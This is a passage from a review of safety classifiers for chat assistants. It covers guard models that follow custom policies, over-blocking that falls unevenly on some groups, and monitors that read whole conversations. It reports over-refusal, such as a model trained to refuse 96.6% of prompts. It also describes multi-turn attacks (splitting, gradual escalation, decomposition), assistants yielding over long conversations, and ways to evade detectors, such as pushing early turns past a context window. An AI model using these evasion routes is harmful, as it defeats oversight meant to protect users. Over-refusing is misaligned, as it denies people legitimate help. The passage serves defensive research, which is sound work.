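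However, Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately left out rules that depend on what the content's author intended or on whether a claim is true. These facts are often what make content ambiguous. Their model can apply a rule about patio doors consistently, but someone still has to decide what the rule should be.

Models also apply exceptions poorly, and policies on fiction and quotation consist largely of exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations and asked which rules of a supplied policy each conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules per policy, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model identified the exact set of broken rules in 38.6% of cases. Adding exceptions and conditional rules, which brought the total to about 29, reduced this to 2.0%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger general model, dropped from 54.0% to 35.3%.

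These figures overstate the practical problem for an operator that only needs to allow or block a message, since it doesn't need the exact set. Asking about one rule at a time, with the related rules already sorted, raised the 2.0% figure to 42.3%, but this takes a separate call for every rule. One common mistake, directly relevant to quoted abuse, was treating a statement that the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else as if the chatbot endorsed it.

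A classifier's verdict may also depend too little on the policy it is given. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking content that broke a policy and deleting from the policy only the rules the content broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model designed for custom policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. If an operator relaxed a rule for novelists, the classifier might keep blocking them.

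### Guard models on Bluesky's policy

The researchers behind *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found a similar weakness on real posts when they compared two guard models with the general models they were built from. All of them received Bluesky's policy of about 3,000 words, and Llama Guard 4 also ran with its own categories. These are the results on 1,000 random posts, of which people judged 2.7% to be unsafe:

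| Model | Policy | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout (general) | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Mistral (general) | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Llama Guard improved when it was given Bluesky's policy, but it still followed the policy less well than Llama 4 Scout. The recall figures are based on only a couple of dozen unsafe posts, so small differences mean little. But Scout also did better on posts Bluesky had already moderated, where it caught 96% of the unsafe ones and Llama Guard caught 61%. On a set of harmless posts from verified organizations, Llama Guard flagged 4.5% and Scout flagged 2.0%.

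Meta trained Llama Guard to judge conversations with chatbots, so judging social media posts is an unfamiliar task for it. Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for the results of Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier whose developers built it to accept new policies phrased as questions. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an F1 of 91.3% on its own test of detailed categories, but the classifier flagged about a third of random Bluesky posts.

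Safety training can make a model better at following policies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger safeguard model scored 46.3% on a test that requires correct labels under several policies at once, while the general model it came from scored 32.5%. Operators choosing a guard model should therefore compare it with its general counterpart on their own policy, since a public benchmark may not reveal the difference.

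The most accurate model in the Bluesky study, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 on random posts and cost roughly one cent per post, which would be about $10,000 a day for a million posts. When it was given past moderation decisions as examples instead of the detailed policy, its F1 was 0.59 and it cost 2.7 times as much. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system that retrieves similar past decisions from a library and classifies new content by a vote of their labels, so the operator changes the policy by editing the library.

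### Asking a person, answering in part or checking the user

OpenAI recommends that policies send ambiguous cases to a human reviewer, but Chakrabarti and colleagues think careful human review is feasible for only a tiny fraction of decisions on large platforms. Annotators working for Ding and colleagues labelled about 25 items an hour from scratch, or 90 when they checked labels that a model had proposed. If a service handles a million messages a day and escalates 1% of them, reviewers would need about 400 hours a day at the slower rate and 110 at the faster one. Reviewers who start from a model's suggestion may also be inclined to accept it.

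A human reviewer usually sees the same text as the classifier and still doesn't know who wrote it or why. When two models disagreed about posts in the Bluesky study, two of the researchers judged whether one decision, both or neither was acceptable. Their agreement was only 0.27 on Cohen's kappa. On posts that one model labeled rude and the other safe, the researchers gave the same answer 40% of the time. In these cases, one model tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it, so both decisions had some basis in the policy. Human review works best when the reviewer can get more context, such as the thread that a post replies to, and works badly when the user is waiting for an answer.

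OpenAI's sample spam policy has a simpler rule for unclear cases: lower the severity by one level and ask for clarification. A teacher can easily explain why she pasted in a list of insults, but a user with bad intentions can lie just as easily, as when a burglar claims to be a householder.

A partial answer avoids relying on what users say about themselves. The assistant could explain which locks protect a patio door without explaining how to open the locks. The householder gets most of what she needs, but a locksmith who needs the method does not. The approach fails when the useful part and the dangerous part are the same, and a user can always ask for the missing part in the next message.

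An assistant trained to refuse less may also produce more replies that a second model finds harmful, as the Qwen team's experiments with a small model suggest. When the researchers rewarded the small model only for output that Qwen3Guard labelled safe, it learned to refuse 96.6% of a test set made up mostly of harmful prompts. After they added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, it refused only 5.3%. WildGuard rated 98.1% of its new replies safe, but a larger Qwen model rated only 86.5% of them safe, compared with 99.7% for the version that refused nearly everything.

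Access for verified users deals more directly with who is asking. A university could vouch for a toxicologist, and the system could then apply a more permissive policy to her account. The operator has to check credentials, protect the records and deal with stolen or shared accounts. Verification also shuts out people who have legitimate reasons but no institution to vouch for them, such as hobbyists and freelance journalists. It establishes someone's job but not what they intend to do with the answer, and it does little for fiction, since novelists have no licence to check.

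### Who bears the errors

A strict policy on ambiguous content does not affect everyone equally. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guard models, and four filters that developers use to clean training data, on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The guard models flagged some groups' mentions far more often than others:

| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
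|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The rates are so high because the comparison included only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. The researchers also counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, which amounts to using its strict mode.

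The Central American figures are probably weak evidence of how the guard models treat ordinary mentions of the region. One of the filters is a list of sexual words, and it matched 99.3% of the Central American sentences, so the models may have reacted to the sexual content rather than the place. The same list matched 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. A test that changed only the identity in otherwise identical sentences would separate the two explanations, but the audit did not include one. Even if vocabulary explains the whole gap, the classifiers may still affect people unequally. For example, a transgender patient asking about surgery has to use anatomical words that a classifier may associate with pornography.

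Two linguistics students also reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guard models flagged. This figure is not a false-positive rate for a chatbot, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students were deciding whether to remove text from training data, not whether an assistant should produce it. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text sexualized sex workers, but marked 22 for keeping because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

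Loose mode reduces over-blocking but can expose other people to harm. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages, the 8B Qwen3Guard's F1 drops from 92.1 in strict mode to 74.8 in loose mode for English, and from 88.4 to 43.5 for Arabic. Loose mode only removes flags, so a drop this large means it misses far more toxic text. An operator that chose loose mode after looking only at English results could leave Arabic speakers with much weaker protection from abuse. To avoid this, it could measure over-blocking and missed toxic text in each language and choose a mode for each.

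## Why checking one turn at a time misses harm spread across a conversation

The right verdict on a message can also depend on the messages before it. The pupil in the earlier homework example obtained a whole essay through eight requests, each of which the policy allowed. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* calls this failure conversational risk accumulation and defines it formally. A conversation S consists of turns t₁, …, tₙ. Let g(tᵢ) be a turn-level classifier's score for a turn and τ its threshold, and let G and θ be the score and threshold of a conversation-level classifier. The failure occurs when three conditions hold:

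1. S as a whole breaks the policy.
2. max g(tᵢ) < τ, so no turn reaches the turn-level threshold.
3. There is some G for which max G(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ, so a score that used the history would have raised the alarm.

In the homework example, g might be 0.1 for every request. G could also start at 0.1 but rise as the finished paragraphs accumulate, passing a threshold of 0.5 at the sixth request.

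The third condition excludes harm that nobody could detect from the conversation, such as a request split across several accounts. Taken literally, it is too easy to meet, because a G that scored every conversation 1 would meet it. A useful G must also score nearly all permitted conversations below θ. The second condition depends on the classifier as well as the conversation. If g is poor enough to miss an openly prohibited message, the definition counts that conversation as a failure too. A researcher who finds many such failures may have picked a weak turn-level classifier.

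Language models' internal activations provide some evidence that the conversation history contains information the latest message lacks. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) ran three automated attack methods against three small open models and compared the models' activations in harmful and harmless conversations. The two became easier to separate in later turns, and generally harder to separate when the researchers removed the earlier turns from the input. They note that attackers' later messages may just be more explicit. That could explain why separation improves over the conversation, but not why it generally worsens when the same final message appears without its history.

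### Weak evidence that adds up

A conversation can break the policy in two different ways without any turn being flagged. In one, each message is slightly suspicious and the suspicion adds up.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations about locks comes from someone planning a burglary. Suppose also that 40% of the burglars' messages ask about opening a lock without leaving traces, and that 25% of everyone else's do, because hobbyists and crime writers are curious about the same thing. Such a message is then 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6 times as likely to come from a burglar. This number is called the likelihood ratio. If the messages are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds by 1.6:

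odds after n turns = (1 / 999) × 1.6ⁿ

| Turns of this kind | Probability that the user is a burglar |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 8 | 4% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 15 | 54% |

A turn-level classifier starts from a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 at every turn, so it gives the twelfth message the same 0.16% probability of harm as the first. A classifier that used the conversation history would give 22%. Almost four in five of the people it flagged at that level would still be innocent, so 22% might justify a closer look but probably not closing an account.

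The example assumes that turns are independent, which makes the results look better than they would be in real conversations. Somebody who asks one question about locks for an innocent reason will probably ask several more for the same reason. If twelve turns contained only as much information as four independent ones, the probability would be about 0.7%. A message can also lower the odds. For example, a question about which lock to buy is more typical of a householder, so its likelihood ratio would be below 1.

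Averaging turn scores cannot catch harm spread across a conversation, as Corll (2026) proves in *Peak + Accumulation*. An average cannot exceed the highest turn score. If every turn scores 0.5, any weighted average is also 0.5, however many turns there are, so it never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Corll's alternative starts from the highest score and adds to it when suspicious turns recur, which gives a conversation with four turns at 0.5 a total of 0.95.

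Corll tested this formula with a simple filter that matches suspicious phrases, such as claims that the assistant is now in a special mode. It caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and flagged 1.2% of about 10,000 harmless ones. The recall is probably inflated, because Corll assembled nearly all of the attacks from the types of phrases the filter looks for. On two other datasets, in which the attackers used innocuous language, the filter caught nothing because no phrases matched and every turn scored zero.

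Sometimes most of the evidence that a request is dangerous is in one earlier message. For example, a user might write that he wants to hurt his former partner and, twenty messages later, ask what time a certain shop closes. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect such messages. In long, deliberately difficult test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT still failed.

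### Harmless parts with a prohibited combination

Checking one turn at a time also misses harm when the parts are harmless and only their combination is prohibited. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) define a decomposition attack as one in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests q₁, …, q_k that together achieve the goal, although none achieves it alone.

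An office assistant can look up the staff directory and the rota, but its policy forbids tracking a colleague's movements. One employee asks which building Marta works in, which evenings she stays late and where she parks. Another asks which building Marta works in, which evenings Tom stays late and where Priya parks. Changing the name doesn't make any single question more harmful, so a turn-level classifier gives both conversations the same three scores. No formula that uses only those scores can distinguish the conversations. A classifier can distinguish them only if it tracks what the assistant has already disclosed about each person.

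The user's intent may not matter here. An employee planning a surprise party for Marta would end up with the same information as a stalker. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) therefore proposes limiting how much prohibited information an assistant is expected to leak over a whole collection of interactions. Limiting each answer separately isn't enough, because many answers that are each within the limit can still leak too much in total.

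Pramod and colleagues measured how much the conversation history helps. They tested several monitors on 582 harmful tasks for AI agents (language models that act through tools such as email), each split into three to thirteen requests. The monitors flagged at most 10% of harmless runs. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of the harmful runs, while one that read the whole history caught 95.6%. These two monitors also had different instructions, but a third monitor that judged the agent's current action, like the first, and had the full history caught 94.3%.

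The monitor without the history caught a surprisingly high 78.4% of harmful runs. If every part had been truly harmless, it should have flagged harmful runs about as often as harmless ones, roughly 10% of the time. But in many of the runs, the agent did something openly harmful several requests before the end. The benchmark therefore includes both tasks that are harmful only when their parts are combined and tasks with a part that is harmful by itself. The gap between the monitors would probably be much wider if the benchmark contained only the first kind.

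Seeing the history also led monitors to flag too soon. Pramod and colleagues checked whether a monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. For the monitor with 95.6% recall, it did in at most 17% of the harmful runs, and for the best of the other monitors, in about half. Nearly all the mistimed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In a live system, some of those flags would interrupt people who were never going to take the harmful step.

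### How conversations get there

A multi-turn attack spreads a request for prohibited content over several turns. In splitting, the version closest to the staff-directory example, the user asks narrow questions, gets an acceptable answer to each, and puts the answers together. Unrelated requests in between make these questions harder to connect. A classifier that reads only the last three messages might never read two of them together.

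In gradual escalation, by contrast, the later requests would look suspicious to anyone who compared them with the first. The user opens with something harmless and goes slightly further each time. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a well-known attack of this type, Crescendo, which uses the assistant's earlier replies to steer it. Each reply makes the next request look like a small extension of something the assistant has already agreed to. *THRD* (2026) points out that one partly helpful reply is rarely a complete violation but is evidence of where the conversation is heading. A turn-level threshold low enough to stop such replies would also stop many ordinary ones.

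*Cognitive Firewall* reports that in 2024, human testers who could use several turns succeeded in more than 70% of their attacks on HarmBench, against defences that single-turn attacks beat less than 10% of the time.

A user's message can also refer to earlier turns, as in "Now do the same for the second one". Even a perfect turn-level classifier can't reliably determine what such a message means. This is probably the easiest case to fix, since the previous few turns usually contain whatever the message refers to. An attacker can make the fix harder by referring to something much further back.

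Multi-turn drift, the gradual movement from permitted to prohibited content, can be deliberate, but it can also happen without an attacker. A person in distress may talk to an assistant for hours without trying to evade its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards were less reliable in long interactions. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that violated the safeguards after many more messages.

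Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured a decline of this kind under deliberate pressure. One copy of a model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal, and another copy played the assistant. They tested three open models on two goals, one involving specialised medical advice and the other weapons, with 2,500 long conversations for each combination of model and goal. Llama Guard 4 judged between 85% and 100% of the assistant's first replies safe. That share fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply and between 15% and 44% by the fifty-first.

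Llama Guard generally rated the simulated user's messages as safer as the same conversations went on. A classifier that checks each user message alone would therefore have the least evidence of harm when the assistant was most likely to give in. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions remain in the context and make further ones more likely. They also caution that the user may still be pursuing the harmful goal indirectly in a message that Llama Guard rates as safe. The simulated user never gave up, so the experiment provides little evidence about how fast an ordinary conversation drifts.

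### What a larger classifier fixes

A practical reason for operators to keep checking single exchanges is that a small classifier can do it with very little compute. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) compared how well two types of model detect harmful answers from an assistant. An encoder processes the whole text at once and outputs a score. A decoder, the type of model behind chat assistants, generates its verdict as text. The smaller encoder in the study processed up to 245 items a second, while Llama Guard 4, a decoder, processed 1.3 on the same hardware.

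Jeon and colleagues trained two encoders, with about 150 million and 400 million parameters, on the majority verdicts of seven existing judges. They tested the encoders, which read only the last exchange of a conversation, on 42,899 answers from four recent models. Some answers followed a single prompt, and others ended a multi-turn attack. In the split attacks, the assistant answered four harmless-looking questions separately, and a last message asked it to combine the answers.

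| | Smaller encoder | Larger encoder |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives, all attacks | 42.2% | 14.6% |
| False negatives, split requests | 50.6% | 11.6% |
| False negatives, single prompts | 30.5% | 13.2% |
| Precision | 0.519 | 0.304 |
| Share of all answers flagged | 4.8% | 13.4% |

Split requests were the hardest attacks for the smaller encoder, which missed half of them. The larger encoder missed fewer of them than of the single prompts, which makes sense because the last exchange in the test contains the combined answer. The harmful content is visible there even though the steps that led to it are missing.

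The larger encoder was not clearly better at separating harmful answers from harmless ones. Jeon and colleagues report an AUROC (the probability that a random harmful answer scores higher than a random harmless one) of 0.939 for the smaller encoder and 0.929 for the larger. The larger encoder flagged almost three times as many answers, so much of the improvement may come from a more sensitive setting. By the reported figures, in every 10,000 answers it caught about 160 more harmful ones but wrongly flagged about 700 more harmless ones. Lowering the smaller encoder's threshold might have had a similar effect.

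The labels are another reason for caution. The seven judges agreed hardly better than chance about split requests, with a kappa of 0.095, so the encoders had few consistent labels to learn from for those requests. For the test, Jeon and colleagues took labels from two public benchmarks and say these describe the original prompt, not the answer. If so, a refusal of a harmful prompt would count as a harmful answer, and a classifier that correctly passed it would be given a false negative. But the reported figures imply that fewer than 5% of the answers had a harmful label, which seems too few for benchmarks built around harmful requests. It is therefore hard to be sure what the false-negative rates measure.

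A larger encoder also can't use turns it never receives. If a user leaves out the last message and combines the four answers themselves, no exchange contains the full result, so an encoder of any size has nothing to flag.

### Whether an output classifier catches the final answer

An output classifier can often stop a multi-turn attack when the assistant finally writes the prohibited answer. Examples include the combined answers in Jeon and colleagues' test and an escalation that ends in explicit instructions. Salmani and Lewis used Llama Guard to judge the replies in their experiment, so an output classifier recognised every reply they counted as unsafe. The number of unsafe replies it missed can't be determined from their figures.

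The objection fails when no single answer is prohibited. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that an attacker who splits a task does not need a prohibited answer. The employee who asked about Marta received three ordinary facts and never had to request a summary. An output classifier that judged each fact correctly would have passed all three.

A classifier may also need an earlier turn to recognise that an answer is prohibited. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get an assistant to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, which is one reason they adopted an exchange classifier. If the user set up the replacement ten turns ago, the classifier needs that turn as well as the latest exchange. The shop example involves no disguised terms, and "six o'clock" is dangerous to tell this user only because of the threat twenty messages earlier.

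Sometimes a classifier flags the final step of an attack, but only after harm has been done. In one of Pramod and colleagues' examples, an agent sends a phishing email, collects the passwords people send back and logs in with them. It sends the stolen data to the attacker about forty messages after committing to the email. Blocking only this last step would keep the data from the attacker, but by then people would have given up their passwords and the agent would have used them.

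In all of these cases except the last, the classifier lacks information that the earlier turns contain. Supplying those turns is necessary, but existing classifiers may use them poorly. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave whole conversations to five existing models, including Llama Guard 3, and had each attach a warning to the user's message when it detected a risk. Three kinds of multi-turn attack succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 83.3% of attempts on average without warnings, and in 66% to 79% with them. GPT-4.1 could still answer after a warning, so the models may have detected more attacks than these figures suggest. A small model that Kuo and colleagues trained on labelled multi-turn conversations reduced the average to 40.7%, although one of the three attacks still succeeded 90% of the time.

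## Building classifiers that read the whole conversation

The simplest way to use earlier turns is to give a guard model the full transcript after every turn and ask for a new verdict. This gets expensive, because the model reads the first turn again at the second turn, the third and every later one. If each user message and each reply has 100 tokens, the classifier reads 200 tokens after the first turn, 400 after the second and 200n after the nth. Over a conversation of n turns, this adds up to

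200 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 100 × n × (n + 1)

| Turns | Tokens read, newest turn only | Tokens read, full transcript every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 42,000 |
| 40 | 8,000 | 164,000 |

If a classifier rereads the whole conversation at every turn, doubling the length of a long conversation roughly quadruples the total number of tokens it reads. Each reading also takes more computation per token as the conversation grows, because each layer of a standard transformer (the architecture behind most language models) compares every token with every other. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu and three colleagues at the security company Zscaler give the example of 24 messages with 256 tokens each. Together they make 6,144 tokens, or about 38 million pairs per layer. An operator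 can avoid some of the repeated work by storing the model's intermediate results between turns, but that takes memory for every open conversation.

A classifier trained on single messages may also perform worse when given a whole conversation. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) tested an ensemble of such classifiers on 2,400 conversations. With nine classifiers and the whole conversation as one input, the ensemble's F1 was 0.704, lower than on single messages.

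The most expensive designs also reason about the transcript before each reply. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do this in four steps:

1. List signs of manipulation in the conversation, from a set of 11 that includes claims of authority and splitting a task into parts.
2. Make the case for an innocent reading and for a hostile one, and score the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
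3. Give the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. Answer fully at 1 or 2, answer with limits at 3, and refuse at 4 or 5.

Seven automated multi-turn attack methods succeeded 14.5% of the time on average against the trained model, compared with 31.4% against the best rival defence and 74.9% against the undefended model. The trained model still complied with 93.3% of requests in tests for excessive refusal. Five of the seven attack methods had also generated its training conversations, so the average is weaker evidence of how well it resists unfamiliar attacks. The model does this reasoning itself, so no separate classifier can stop the reply if the reasoning goes wrong.

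### Keeping only the user's messages

Shortening what the guard model reads takes less compute. In *Defensive M2S* (M2S means "multi-turn to single-turn"), Kim (2026) put the user's messages from each conversation in a bulleted list and discarded every reply. Kim fine-tuned three guard models on these lists and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on full conversations, using SafeDialBench, a public benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks.

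For Qwen3Guard, the average input shrank from 3,231 tokens to 173, and recall rose from 54.9% to 93.8%. The other combinations did much worse:

| Recall | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% |

Replacing the hyphens with numbers lowered Qwen3Guard's recall by 60 points, although the user's words were the same. With a third format, which arranged the messages like Python code, its recall was 30.6%. The 93.8% result was the best of nine combinations, so an operator could not assume that another model, or even another list style, would match it. The training set was also small, with 779 conversations.

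Kim reports no false-positive rate on SafeDialBench, so the 93.8% could partly reflect a tendency to flag harmless conversations too. The only false-positive rates come from a different model and dataset, where Llama Guard with bulleted lists caught 98% of 102 attacks and flagged one of 93 harmless conversations (1.1%).

Kim drops the replies because the user's messages contain most of the evidence of intent, while the replies take up most of the tokens. In the earlier staff-directory example, the list would still show three questions about Marta, but not whether the assistant had answered them. If the options were in a reply, the list would also not show what "the second one" meant. Kim acknowledges that the method can miss an assistant that has begun to comply. Kim did not test the method against attackers who know about the compression and could try to get the assistant to write the incriminating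 parts.

The list also gets longer with every turn, so if the classifier rereads it each time, the total text it reads still grows with the square of the number of turns, though from a much lower starting point. The linear growth that Kim calculates applies to training, where each conversation supplies one finished list instead of a separate example for every turn. This helped cut the training data from 15.7 million tokens to 169,000. However, a classifier trained only on finished attacks may be slow to recognise half-finished ones.

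### Encoding each message separately

Hu and colleagues keep both sides of the conversation but avoid comparing every token with every other. Their detector has two levels:

1. An encoder reads each message on its own, up to 256 tokens. It produces one vector that summarises the message and one vector for each token.
2. A second, smaller network reads the summaries in order and compares them with one another, which lets it notice an escalation or a return to a refused subject.
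3. The second network can also look up individual tokens in any message, so a telling phrase is not lost in the summary.
4. The detector combines the results into a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

Reading 24 messages of 256 tokens separately requires comparing about 1.6 million token pairs per layer (24 × 256²), instead of 38 million. The second network adds little computation because it compares only 24 summary vectors. An operator could also store these vectors and encode only the newest message at each turn.

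On 14,038 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations, for an F1 of 0.9394. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model in the comparison, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. Hu and colleagues give Opus an F1 of 0.869, but the F1 calculated from its precision and recall is 0.84, so the detector's lead was probably larger than they reported.

Replacing the second network with a plain average of the message vectors lowered recall to 75.6%. An average dilutes a few suspicious messages among many ordinary ones, the same problem Corll proved for averages of turn scores. Removing only the token lookup barely changed recall (90.8%) but raised the false-positive rate to 5.1%. Without the lookup, the detector apparently reacted to harmless conversations that only resemble an escalation, such as a tutorial that gets steadily harder.

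The comparison with Opus is uneven because the detector's 98,626 training conversations cover many of the same attack strategies as the test, while the general models got no such training. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared an opening or closing message with the training set, but this does not catch paraphrases. They also did not compare the detector with a model that was trained on the same data and read the full transcript. Their "concatenation" baseline was a general Llama model that saw only the last four messages, so it is unclear how much accuracy the two-level design loses in exchange for its lower cost.

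The detector reads only the first 256 tokens of each message, roughly 190 English words. It also keeps only the latest 24 messages (12 turns as this reference counts them), while the longest conversation in the benchmark has 102 messages. A user could push the revealing start of a conversation out of range by sending enough further messages, and someone who knows the token limit could put the real request at the end of a long pasted document.

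Another way to shorten the history is to store what the messages mention. *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extracts entities from each user message, links them to the message and merges everything into one growing graph. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links, then classifies the newest message and can connect it to something the user mentioned much earlier. Once the graph exceeds a set size, the system limits computation by dropping entities linked only to messages that seem less relevant. It can therefore lose a fact whose importance becomes clear only later.

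### Keeping a running score

The designs that use the least compute don't reread the transcript. *DeepContext* (2026) describes a classifier that updates a compact memory after each turn and uses that memory to classify the conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, by Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, describes one that instead tracks three signals a person can inspect.

The first is drift from the opening topic. The system converts the user's original purpose and a summary of the current conversation into vectors, e₀ and e_t, and calculates

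S₁ = 1 − cos(e₀, e_t)

A value of 0 means that the vectors point the same way, and 1 means that they are unrelated.

The second signal measures how much sensitive information the assistant has disclosed about each person or organisation. Each disclosed fact adds a weight: 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. The score is

S₂ = Σ (w × a²) / Σ w_max

where w is the weight of the facts disclosed about one entity, a is the share of its possible facts disclosed so far, and w_max is the weight if all of them were disclosed. Squaring a makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than scattered facts.

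Suppose each colleague has six facts that the assistant could disclose. Name, employer and role are public, contact details are internal, building is confidential and working hours are restricted, so w_max is 0.80. If the assistant discloses Marta's name, role, building and hours, S₂ is 0.65 × (4/6)² / 0.80, or 0.36. If it discloses Marta's role, Tom's building and Priya's hours, along with all three names, S₂ is 0.03. A turn-level classifier would not distinguish these two conversations.

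But the denominator covers every entity in the conversation, so as the formula is written, mentioning ten other people by name would cut Marta's 0.36 to about 0.03 without hiding anything about her. Mishra and colleagues list spreading disclosures across many entities as a possible way to evade detection.

The third signal, S₃, measures whether refusals are becoming less frequent. The system marks each recent reply as a refusal or not, fits a straight line to the marks and uses the slope with its sign reversed as the score. An assistant that refused three times and then complied three times scores about 0.26. One that complied from the start scores 0, so this signal misses an attack that never triggers a refusal. It also reacts late, because it needs several replies to show a trend.

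By default, the system rescales the signals and combines them with weights of 0.35 for drift, 0.45 for disclosure and 0.20 for refusals. The researchers tested the combined score on CRA-Bench, a set of 1,200 conversations they generated from templates. Half are attacks and half are benign twins, which are harmless conversations on the same kinds of topic. Every conversation has eight user turns.

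They report most results as AUROC, the share of attack-harmless pairs in which the attack scores higher. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless conversations score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scores give about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means harmless conversations tend to score higher than attacks. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can have a high AUROC and still work badly at the threshold an operator chose.

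The combined score had an AUROC of 0.598, not much better than chance. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two thirds of the benign twins. Its AUROC was 0.985 on split requests and 1.000 on attempts to wear down refusals, but only 0.159 on attacks that collect facts about a person, where it usually scored the benign twins higher than the attacks. Those twins asked about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the name-recognition software counted more names in them than in attacks on invented people.

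Mishra and colleagues then trained CRA-Net, a small recurrent network with 52,000 parameters, to combine the signals. For each turn, it takes eight numbers as input, including the three signals, the length of the reply and the turn number. Its AUROC on the same benchmark was 0.993.

These designs save little computing time. Calculating the signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation, while the smallest Llama Guard 3 model read a whole eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds. In a 128-turn conversation, calculating the signals took 1.7 seconds per turn, because the published program recalculates them from the beginning each time. CRA-Net itself needs only 0.2 milliseconds, so a program that updated the signals instead could be much faster.

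Corll's running score of suspicious phrases needs even less compute because it doesn't use a language model. Its false alarms came from role-play, creative writing and ordinary discussion of AI that used the listed phrases. Of the 54 attacks it missed, 39 used only low-weight phrases, and the other 15 opened with harmless turns that lowered the share of matching messages. Corll's test set also labels as benign 60 conversations that each contain one injected attack message, so the filter was scored as correct when it passed all 60.

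### How a benchmark can mislead

Some of the best results for these designs come from tests that a classifier can pass without understanding the conversation. CoSafe, a public dataset, is an extreme case. In the version that Mishra and colleagues used, each of the 750 gradual attacks has three user turns and each of the other 1,050 conversations has one, so counting user turns is enough to get an AUROC of 1.0. The combined score's AUROC of 0.9999 on this dataset is therefore not evidence that its signals work.

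Many of the one-turn conversations in CoSafe are direct requests for harmful content, and count as negative examples only because they are not gradual attacks. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the text, had an AUROC of just 0.659, probably because it found harmful requests in both the positive and negative examples. With its threshold taken from CoSafe, the combined score flagged all 120 ordinary conversations tested from ShareGPT, a collection of chats shared by users.

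When the CoSafe attacks were compared with ShareGPT conversations of the same length, the combined score's AUROC fell to 0.083. The drift signal was the main reason, since benign users change the subject freely, while someone pursuing a harmful goal often stays close to it.

Templates cause a similar problem, because a classifier can learn their wording. For *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built 500 attacks that all followed the same five-turn plan: an academic question, a narrower one, a fictional setting, a request for more detail and finally a known harmful prompt. A LightGBM classifier, which used word frequencies and scored each message separately, flagged every conversation, typically at the second turn.

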